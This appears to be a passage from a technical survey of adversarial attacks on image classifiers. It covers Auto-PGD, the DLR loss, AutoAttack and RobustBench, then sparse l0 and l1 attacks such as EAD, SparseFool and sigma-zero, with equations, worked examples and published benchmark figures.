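With a fixed step size, PGD's loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running it longer adds little. Very small steps delay the plateau but don't improve the final result. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to how strong an attack was.

Croce and Hein's alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps that explore the whole ball of allowed perturbations and shortens them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of iterations. Under ℓ∞ it works as follows:

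1. Set the step size η to 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball in one step.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point $x_k$ to reach a trial point, $z = \Pi(x_k + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L))$, where Π is the projection.
3. Add momentum by mixing this step with the previous one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

4. Store the new point if its loss is the highest so far.
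5. At certain checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since.
6. After halving η, return to the stored point and continue from there.

Suppose the last step took one pixel's change from +6 to +2 levels, the pixel's gradient is now positive, and η is 4 levels. The trial point has a change of +6, which is where plain PGD would stop. The momentum update gives 2 + 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = +4, so the change rises by 2 levels instead of 4.

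The checkpoints become more frequent as the run goes on. In a run of 100 iterations, they come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first one, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised the loss for η to stay the same. With ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16 levels, and halving it at all eight checkpoints would reduce it to a sixteenth of a level. A run of 1,000 iterations has its first checkpoint after 220, so it explores for longer.

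Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, giving each attack 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows average robust accuracy. The PGD column uses momentum and a step size of ε/4, the fixed setting that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner's logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
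| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss affected average robust accuracy more than the step-size rule did. Auto-PGD's step-size rule lowered it by one or two percentage points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by at least four.

Auto-PGD also beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 to 37 of the 43 models, depending on the loss. It lost mostly on models where PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these models mask their gradients, and that PGD with such large steps works as a partly informed random search.

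### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy depends on how large the logits are. Defensive distillation had exploited this by accident, and any model with large logits can cause the same problem. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids it by dividing one gap between logits by another:

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}$$

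Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither. The table shows the effect of multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by ten when the first class is the true one.

| | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 20, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.665 | 0.99995 |
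| Derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the true logit | −0.335 | −0.000045 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the second column, the true logit's gradient with respect to the image is ten times larger than in the first, but its contribution to the cross-entropy gradient is about 740 times smaller.

Small gradients don't weaken an ℓ∞ attack that uses only their signs, but the attack can fail when the logits are so large that the whole gradient rounds to zero. On one CIFAR-10 network with this problem, robust accuracy was 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.2% under a targeted version with the DLR loss.

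The denominator also helps guide the attack. While the model classifies the input correctly, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it rises as the second-highest logit approaches that of the true class while the third stays lower. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input. Carlini and Wagner's logit difference has a similar numerator but no denominator, so extreme scaling of the logits could in principle make it fail. In Croce and Hein's tests, the logit difference was up to 21 percentage points worse than the DLR loss on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

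### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
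4. Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps a change if it helps, for up to 5,000 queries.

The targeted DLR loss puts the target's logit in the numerator and replaces $f_{(3)}$ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without that replacement, the loss would be constant at −1 whenever the target ranked third, so its gradient would be zero. Targeting makes the attack much stronger on some models. On one CIFAR-10 network, untargeted Auto-PGD with five restarts left 48.4% accuracy and the targeted version left 35.9%.

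AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs, because the other three parts all use gradients and gradient masking could defeat them together. When every attack fails on an image, the test uses 2,000 queries for the two Auto-PGD parts and 5,000 for Square Attack, plus those for FAB.

The results for six models show why Croce and Hein combined several attacks. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

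| Model | Published claim | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
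| Alternative training loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable of the four attacks in AutoAttack, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack on any model in Croce and Hein's study. They report that, on their worst models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fell behind by 89 points, FAB by 59 and Square Attack by 70. The Square Attack figure looks too low, since they also list a model with 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted Auto-PGD.

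*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of its AutoAttack tests because FAB was much less effective on the paper's models. Omitting it is reasonable for well-behaved adversarially trained networks, but FAB was the strongest single attack on five of Croce and Hein's models. Four of those five had either lost more than 20 points from their published figures or lost nearly all their accuracy to gradient problems in one of the other attacks.

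### How published defences fared

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was for an MNIST model, from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points above the published figure, which the model's developers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

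Some of the smaller drops may have other causes. A few papers had tested only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models themselves. These differences are too small to explain the largest drops.

They also tested randomised defences in nine settings, averaging 20 gradients per step. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. All nine figures fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

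The new figures also changed the ranking of the defences. Eight of the deterministic CIFAR-10 models had published robust accuracies above the 47.04% reported for Mądry's network but turned out to be less robust. The most robust models all used variants of adversarial training, often with extra data.

One MNIST model has a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, as its inventors proved. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the attack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images. The larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models have no such proof, so AutoAttack could miss them for a much larger share of images.

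### RobustBench

Several of AutoAttack's creators made it the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard. *RobustBench* requires that a model have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the designs that masked gradients in earlier defences. They might also exclude a good defence, a bias that the organisers acknowledge.

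The leaderboard gives each model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, is 8/255 for ℓ∞ or 0.5 for ℓ2. On ImageNet it is 4/255 for ℓ∞, and the test uses a fixed sample of 5,000 images. The leaderboard also shows a lower robust accuracy if another attack has found one. Separate tables cover non-adversarial image corruptions.

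RobustBench also warns that AutoAttack may have failed if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it shouldn't find many adversarial examples that the others missed. The software thus automatically checks for one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

Across four random seeds, the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack had a standard deviation below 0.02 points. The results are therefore easy to reproduce, but all the runs could still miss the same adversarial examples.

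In late 2020, the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed 65.87% as the best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy under ℓ∞. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists these more recent leaders, all of which use a method called MeanSparse.

| Dataset and norm | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
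| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* instead ranks a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson first on CIFAR-10. It may have used an earlier version of the table, or left out MeanSparse because MeanSparse modifies already trained networks.

The newest model in Bunzel's copy of the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the top scores had not changed for about two years. The leading CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, with changes that people barely notice. It also makes more mistakes on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, whose accuracy Bunzel puts at 99.5%.

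### Stronger and cheaper alternatives

AutoAttack is slow on robust models because most images survive the early attacks and must also go through the later ones. *RobustBench* reports 11.8 hours on one graphics card for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, a million images of the same size would take about seven weeks. Several groups have tried to get a lower robust accuracy, a shorter running time, or both.

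Adaptive Auto Attack, from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), saves iterations in two ways. It replaces random starts with directions it has learned work well on the target model, and it stops attacking images that seem difficult so that it can spend the iterations on others. The paper covers 35 defences on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, and describes the method as more efficient and more reliable than AutoAttack. Abandoned images count as robust, so a wrong guess about which images are difficult would make the model look more robust than it is.

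Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, present AutoAE, which automatically builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack that brings the most improvement per extra iteration. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 images in 50 iterations and attack B succeeds on 50 in 100. AutoAE adds A first, because it gains 0.8 images per iteration against B's 0.5. If B would then succeed on only 20 of the remaining images in its 100 iterations, and attack C would succeed on 15 of them in 50, AutoAE adds C next, because it gains 0.3 images per iteration against B's 0.2.

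Liu and colleagues prove that this gives an ensemble within a constant factor of the best one for a given defence. The proof covers only the defence used to build the ensemble, so how well the ensemble works on other models has to be tested. They built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2 and ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences. The ensembles did at least as well as existing ones on all but one defence and beat the best known result on 29.

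A count of wins doesn't measure how large the gains were, and similar attacks may have little left to gain on strong adversarially trained models. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, adding another targeted attack to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.06 points.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) changes only the choice of target classes. AutoAttack targets the wrong classes with the highest logits, but these may not have the nearest boundaries. MALT assumes that the network is almost linear over the relevant distances, so it ranks each class by its logit gap to the correct class divided by the length of the gradient difference, much as DeepFool does. If one class trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 1, its boundary is about 2 away. If another trails by 3 with a gradient difference of length 3, its boundary is only about 1 away, which makes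 it a better target.

MALT then runs Auto-PGD towards the chosen classes. It beat AutoAttack on several robust models on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and ran more than five times faster. Choosing targets well should matter less on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack's nine targets already include every wrong class. A tester who uses MALT alone could miss gradient masking, because every part of MALT relies on gradients.

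The probability margin attack, from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), is a single attack meant for very large test sets. It is PGD with a random start and a loss based on the gap in probability between the true class and the most probable wrong class. The step size falls from 2ε to nearly zero along a cosine curve, then jumps back to 2ε and falls again, so the attack can try again to leave a poor local maximum. Each step takes two queries, so one run of 100 steps would take 200, a tenth of the number AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD parts use on an image that withstands both.

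The choice of loss is surprising because a similar loss often failed in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. But their attack had to balance the loss against the size of the perturbation, whereas a sign-based attack with a fixed budget does not. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be underconfident, according to *RobustBench*, so their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, where the gradient vanishes. On a model with very large logits, the probability margin could fail just as cross-entropy does.

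### Objections to a fixed test

Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack, as RobustBench uses it, tests each model at a single ε, although a different ε can change which model looks more robust. They also point out that a high score could mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and AutoAttack provides no measure of how far its result is from the best known one. It used up to 7,566 queries in their tests, and users can't choose to run fewer and accept a less accurate result, or run more to get a better one.

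Defences may also become tuned to AutoAttack, because anyone can download it and run it during development. A researcher who tries 50 versions of a defence and publishes the one with the best score will tend to pick one on which AutoAttack happens to fail, even without meaning to. A gain of a few tenths of a point on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of progress.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the "minimal test" for any new defence, not as a definitive one. The RobustBench organisers take the same view and accept results from adaptive attacks. They also invite people to submit better attacks, and have said they will change the standard test if another one consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. In 2026, Bunzel still described AutoAttack as the standard.

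A fixed test is useful because adaptive attacks take a lot of skilled work and different testers may carry them out differently. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, so a fixed test can't replace adaptive attacks. It can still catch many false claims with little work, as it did for the 13 models that lost more than 10 points.

k-Winners-Take-All is a good example of how much a fixed test can leave undone. AutoAttack left one network with this defence at 18.5% robust accuracy, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once brought it down to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack brought an adversarially trained network with the same defence close to zero.

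## From 2015: attacks that change few pixels

A network can be fairly robust to small changes in every pixel and still be fragile when a few pixels change a lot. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, had to change only 11 of the same network's 3,072 input values to get a wrong label on the median test image.

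Sparse perturbations like these need their own attacks because the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed values, has no useful gradient. The count stays constant until the change to some value reaches or leaves zero. Finding the smallest count is also NP-hard. Many attacks therefore use the ℓ1 norm, which has a useful gradient and also tends to produce sparse changes, but the limits on pixel values complicate ℓ1 attacks more than ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks.

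Published counts also differ in whether they measure changed pixels or changed channel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three colour channels each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing 24 values can therefore affect between 8 and 24 pixels. MNIST images are greyscale, with one value per pixel, so the two counts are the same.

### The saliency-map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced a targeted attack that changes two pixels at a time. It computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives of every class's output F_j with respect to every input. To move an image towards class t by brightening pixels, it gives pixel i the score

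$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left|\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

if brightening the pixel raises the target's output and lowers the total of the others, and zero otherwise. The attack then works as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. For every pair of pixels, add the two pixels' derivatives together and compute the pair's score.
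3. Raise the best pair to full brightness and remove both pixels from the search.
4. Repeat until the model predicts t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

The attack uses pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but their summed derivatives, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both and give a score of 26.6.

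These numbers are possible for logits but not for probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues say the network outputs. Probabilities sum to one, so the other classes' derivatives always add up to the negative of the target's. With probabilities, the best pair would therefore be the two pixels with the largest target derivatives.

On MNIST, the attack reached its target 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. It is greedy, so a pixel it has brightened stays bright even if later changes make the brightening unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction, restoring pixels one by one.

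The pair search also scales badly to larger images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels to score at each step, while an ImageNet network with 268,203 inputs has about 36 billion pairs.

### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack:

$$\min_\delta \; c \cdot h(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

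Here h is Carlini and Wagner's logit difference, and setting β = 0 gives their ℓ2 attack. Statisticians call the combination of the two penalties an elastic net.

Each iteration of EAD takes a gradient step on the first and last terms, then moves every change towards zero by β, which is the same kind of ℓ1 proximal step that PDPGD later used. It then clips the pixel values to the valid range. EAD also uses momentum, and by default it searches over nine values of c with 1,000 iterations for each.

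The table shows the effect of β on MNIST with random target classes.

| β | Mean ℓ1 | Mean ℓ2 | Mean ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.95 | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.40 | 0.85 |

A larger β reduces the total change but concentrates it, so the largest single change grows.

Chen and colleagues also tried minimising the same objective with Carlini and Wagner's tanh variables. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the mean ℓ1 size only from 22.46 to 22.27, and they concluded that the tanh method doesn't suit the ℓ1 penalty. Their comparison with EAD probably exaggerates the problem, because EAD uses β itself as the shrinkage threshold instead of the standard β times the step size. At EAD's initial step size of 0.01, this makes the ℓ1 penalty a hundred times stronger than in the written objective. With the easiest target class for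 each image, tanh with β = 0.01 gave a mean ℓ1 size of 12.98, close to the 12.79 that EAD reached with β = 0.0001.

EAD still found much smaller ℓ1 perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack. The mean ℓ1 norms, summed over colour channels, were 6.07 for EAD and 13.62 for Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10, and 40.9 and 232.2 on ImageNet. However, a small ℓ1 norm can come from many tiny changes. On the CIFAR-10 network where σ-zero changed a median of 11 values, EAD changed 90.

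### SparseFool and ℓ0 projected gradient descent

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) adapted DeepFool to sparse perturbations. It first runs DeepFool to find a point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary there as a plane. It then moves the input value with the largest weight until the image reaches the plane or the value reaches its limit. If the value reaches its limit first, SparseFool moves the value with the next largest weight. If the label has not changed by the end, it repeats the procedure.

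In the linear example from the first section, the smallest ℓ1 attack lowers the first value by 0.35. If that value could fall by only 0.2, the score would drop by 0.4 instead of the required 0.7. SparseFool would then raise the second value by 0.3 to make up the difference.

According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), SparseFool ran 4.7 times faster than the saliency-map attack on MNIST, and its perturbations were 2.9 times sparser. On ImageNet it changed 0.21% of the pixels on average and took about seven seconds per image. Changing the same number of randomly chosen elements in each channel fooled the networks far less often.

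Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, instead adapted projected gradient descent to a fixed ℓ0 budget of k pixels. After each gradient step, their attack, PGD₀, keeps the changes to the k pixels that leave the image closest to the result of that step and restores the other pixels to their original values. With k = 2, for example, changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three grey pixels become 0.5, 0.3 and 0, if all three changed pixel values are within the valid range.

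In one of their comparisons, with a budget of 100 pixels, PGD₀ succeeded on 39.3% of images and SparseFool on 49.4%. CornerSearch, from the same paper, succeeded on 64.0% without using gradients. It tries extreme colours for individual pixels, then combines the most promising ones. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as a warning sign, and here it suggests that PGD₀ optimises poorly. One likely reason is that the projection undoes small changes at every step, so a pixel outside the current k can't gradually build up a useful change.

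### ℓ1 Auto-PGD and the exact projection

An ordinary ℓ1 version of PGD projects onto the ball and then clips the pixel values, as ℓ2 PGD does, but under ℓ1 the clipping can leave much of the perturbation budget unused.

Projection onto an ℓ1 ball subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero. Suppose three values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the ℓ1 budget is 0.4, and a gradient step would change the values by +0.8, +0.3 and +0.1. Projection subtracts 0.4, which leaves changes of (0.4, 0, 0) and uses the whole budget. But the first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so clipping reduces the changes to (0.1, 0, 0) and leaves three quarters of the budget unused.

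Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, project onto the ball and the box together. Their method finds the amount λ to subtract while taking each value's limit into account:

$$\sum_i \max\left(0,\; \min(|v_i| - \lambda,\; \gamma_i)\right) = \varepsilon$$

where vᵢ is the proposed change and γᵢ is how far the value can move in that direction. In the example, λ = 0.05 gives changes of (0.1, 0.25, 0.05), which add up to 0.4. If the clipped changes already fit the budget, no subtraction is necessary. The exact projection takes essentially the same time as projecting onto the ball alone.

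The box also changes the best direction for a step. Without it, the steepest ℓ1 step puts the whole budget on the value with the largest gradient, but the box limits how far that value can move. The best step therefore moves it to its limit, then moves the value with the next-largest gradient, and so on until the budget is used up. Croce and Hein show that, for budgets in the usual range, this step changes more than 2ε values of a random image on average, or more than 24 of the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 12.

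Steps that sparse would explore too slowly, so ℓ1 Auto-PGD starts with steps that change a fifth of the values. At regular checkpoints, it counts the values changed in the best perturbation so far and divides by 1.5 to set how many values each of the next steps changes. If that number has hardly fallen since the last checkpoint, the attack reduces the step size. Otherwise, it resets the step size to its maximum and restarts from the best point. Croce and Hein recommend spending 30% of the iterations with a budget of 3ε and 30% with 2ε, then projecting the result into the real budget of ε and continuing from there.

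The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at ε = 12 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The gradient attacks ran for 100 iterations, except EAD, which ran 100 for each of nine constants. Square Attack used 5,000 queries. SLIDE is an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD that updates a fixed share of the values.

| Network | Clean | EAD | SLIDE | Brendel–Bethge | ℓ1 Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
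| Trained with ℓ1 Auto-PGD | 87.1 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 61.3 | 71.8 |
| Trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 82.1 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 63.5 |
| Trained against ℓ2 | 91.5 | 40.3 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 30.2 | 52.7 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ | 90.3 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 34.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.4 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 20.2 |

ℓ1 Auto-PGD did best on every network in the table except k-Winners-Take-All, which masks its gradients. Much of its advantage is speed. When Croce and Hein gave the Brendel–Bethge attack ten restarts and ℓ1 Auto-PGD a similar budget, the Brendel–Bethge attack came within 2.2 points or did better on 11 of 12 networks.

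Croce and Hein also built an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, which combines ℓ1 Auto-PGD (run with two losses), FAB and an adapted Square Attack. It reduced one defence's robust accuracy from a published 59.6% to 7.6%. It reduced another's from 81.2% to 15.1%, although they had to retrain that model.

A better attack also made ℓ1 adversarial training work. An earlier attempt with ordinary ℓ1 PGD produced a network with less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12. Croce and Hein saw catastrophic overfitting even with multi-step ℓ1 PGD, but training with ten steps of ℓ1 Auto-PGD gave a network with about 60% robust accuracy. They suspect that ordinary ℓ1 PGD always produces similarly sparse perturbations, so the network is never trained on the rest of the allowed set.

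### How σ-zero works

σ-zero returns to the ℓ0 problem and replaces the count with a smooth function that has a gradient. With d input values, it minimises

$$L(x+\delta, y) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Each term of the sum is zero for an unchanged value and close to one for a change much larger than √σ. The table shows this smooth count for the perturbation (0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0), whose true ℓ0 norm is 3.

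| σ | Term for 0.5 | Term for 0.1 | Term for 0.01 | Smooth count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.962 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 1.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 2.00 |
| 0.000001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 2.99 |

A smaller σ gives a more accurate count but a flatter function. At a change of 0.1, the slope is 1.65 with σ = 0.001 and only 0.002 with σ = 0.000001. Cinà and colleagues use σ = 0.001, so a change of about 8/255 counts as half.

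The loss L is the margin by which the true class leads, cut off at zero, plus 1 if the label is still correct. The extra 1 has no gradient. While the label is correct, the margin usually dominates the gradient, because the smooth count is divided by d. Once the label is wrong, the loss is flat and only the smooth count has a gradient. The attack therefore switches between causing an error and making the perturbation sparser, without a constant c to tune. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats these steps:

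1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Subtract η times this gradient from δ and clip the pixel values. The step size η starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve.
3. Set every entry of δ smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ by 0.01η if the model misclassifies the image, and lower it by the same amount if not.
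5. Store δ if it causes an error and has fewer nonzero entries than any earlier success.

Dividing by the largest entry matters most after the label changes, when the gradient of the smooth count may be tiny. Without the division, the steps would be too small to make much progress.

The threshold is necessary because gradient descent shrinks changes but rarely makes them exactly zero. For example, with τ = 0.3, a perturbation of (0.45, −0.28, 0.33, 0.02) becomes (0.45, 0, 0.33, 0). If the image is still misclassified and η = 1, the threshold rises to 0.31.

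Cinà and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 values. Without normalisation it changed 65, and with normalisation but no threshold it changed 3,070, almost the whole image. Keeping the threshold fixed at 0.3 left the median at 32, and on a second network it raised the median only from 20 to 21. The threshold is therefore the main reason the perturbation is sparse, but adjusting it during the run adds little on these networks. This may explain why varying σ from 0.01 to 0.000001 hardly affected the results.

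### σ-zero against earlier ℓ0 attacks

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with earlier attacks at 1,000 iterations, using the same settings for every network. The table gives the median number of changed values, counting each colour channel separately. VFGA adds random noise to selected inputs.

| Attack | MNIST, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 |
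|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 469 | 3,072 | 3,072 | – |
| EAD | 49 | 90 | 800 | 460 |
| PDPGD | 38 | 63 | 75 | – |
| VFGA | 27 | 24 | 51 | 14 |
| FMN | 29 | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 19 | 16 | 34 | 7 |
| σ-zero | 16 | 11 | 32 | 5 |

SparseFool's medians on CIFAR-10 correspond to changing every value in the image. This is so far from its earlier results that the cause is more likely to be the implementation or the settings than the method.

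σ-zero's closest rival was the Brendel–Bethge attack, which came within two values of it on the ℓ1-trained network. The larger difference was in running time. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, both attacks used about 2,000 queries per image, but σ-zero took 1.2 seconds and the Brendel–Bethge attack 232. Query counts leave out the time that the Brendel–Bethge attack spends in its solver.

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, stopping σ-zero once it found a perturbation within the budget. Sparse-RS, a gradient-free random search, ran for twice as many iterations because it needs only forward passes. These are the success rates in per cent for three budgets, again counted in channel values.

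| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞: 24 values | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1: 50 values | ImageNet, robust transformer: 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 38.2 | 36.2 | – |
| Sparse-RS | 72.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 66.4 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| σ-zero | 77.1 | 73.0 | 78.8 |

They report that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations, losing only to Sparse-PGD on one CIFAR-10 network. But their results also show Sparse-RS doing slightly better on an MNIST network, where it succeeded on 98.9% of images with 24 values and σ-zero on 98.1%.

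Sparse-PGD may also improve with more iterations. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) runs the attack for 10,000 iterations and combines it with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack. Cinà and colleagues tried up to 5,000 iterations and found that σ-zero either stayed ahead of the other attacks or worked well alongside them. AttackBench, which shares several authors with the σ-zero paper, also ranked σ-zero above the other ℓ0 attacks.

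### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes?

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how an attack distributes it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) asked how often ℓ1 attacks still succeed when they can't change any single colour-channel value by much. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed, capped the change to each value, and lowered the cap in stages from 1 to 2/255.

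Shirian and colleagues tested ℓ1 Auto-PGD, SLIDE and the ℓ1 version of FMN on six ordinarily trained networks, 18 combinations in all. The attacks kept their original objectives, but when a cap was set, they projected onto the ball, the cap and the pixel box together. The ℓ1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

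All 18 combinations met this condition with a cap of 32/255 or lower. At the selected caps, the attacks typically kept 97% of their success, while the largest change to a single value fell by 80%. The perturbations also spread over nearly three times as many values, according to a measure that equals 1 when all the change is in one value and 4 when four values share it equally. These are some of the results for individual networks:

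| Network and dataset | Attack | Selected cap | Success without cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 Auto-PGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | ℓ1 Auto-PGD | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | FMN | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ1 Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ℓ1 Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |

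An attack has to enforce the cap while it searches. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, FMN succeeded on about 92% of images when it enforced a cap of 16/255 at every step, but on only 3.8% when Shirian and colleagues ran it without a cap and clipped the finished perturbation to the same limit. Clipping removes part of the perturbation after the search has ended, so the attack can't make up for the loss elsewhere in the image.

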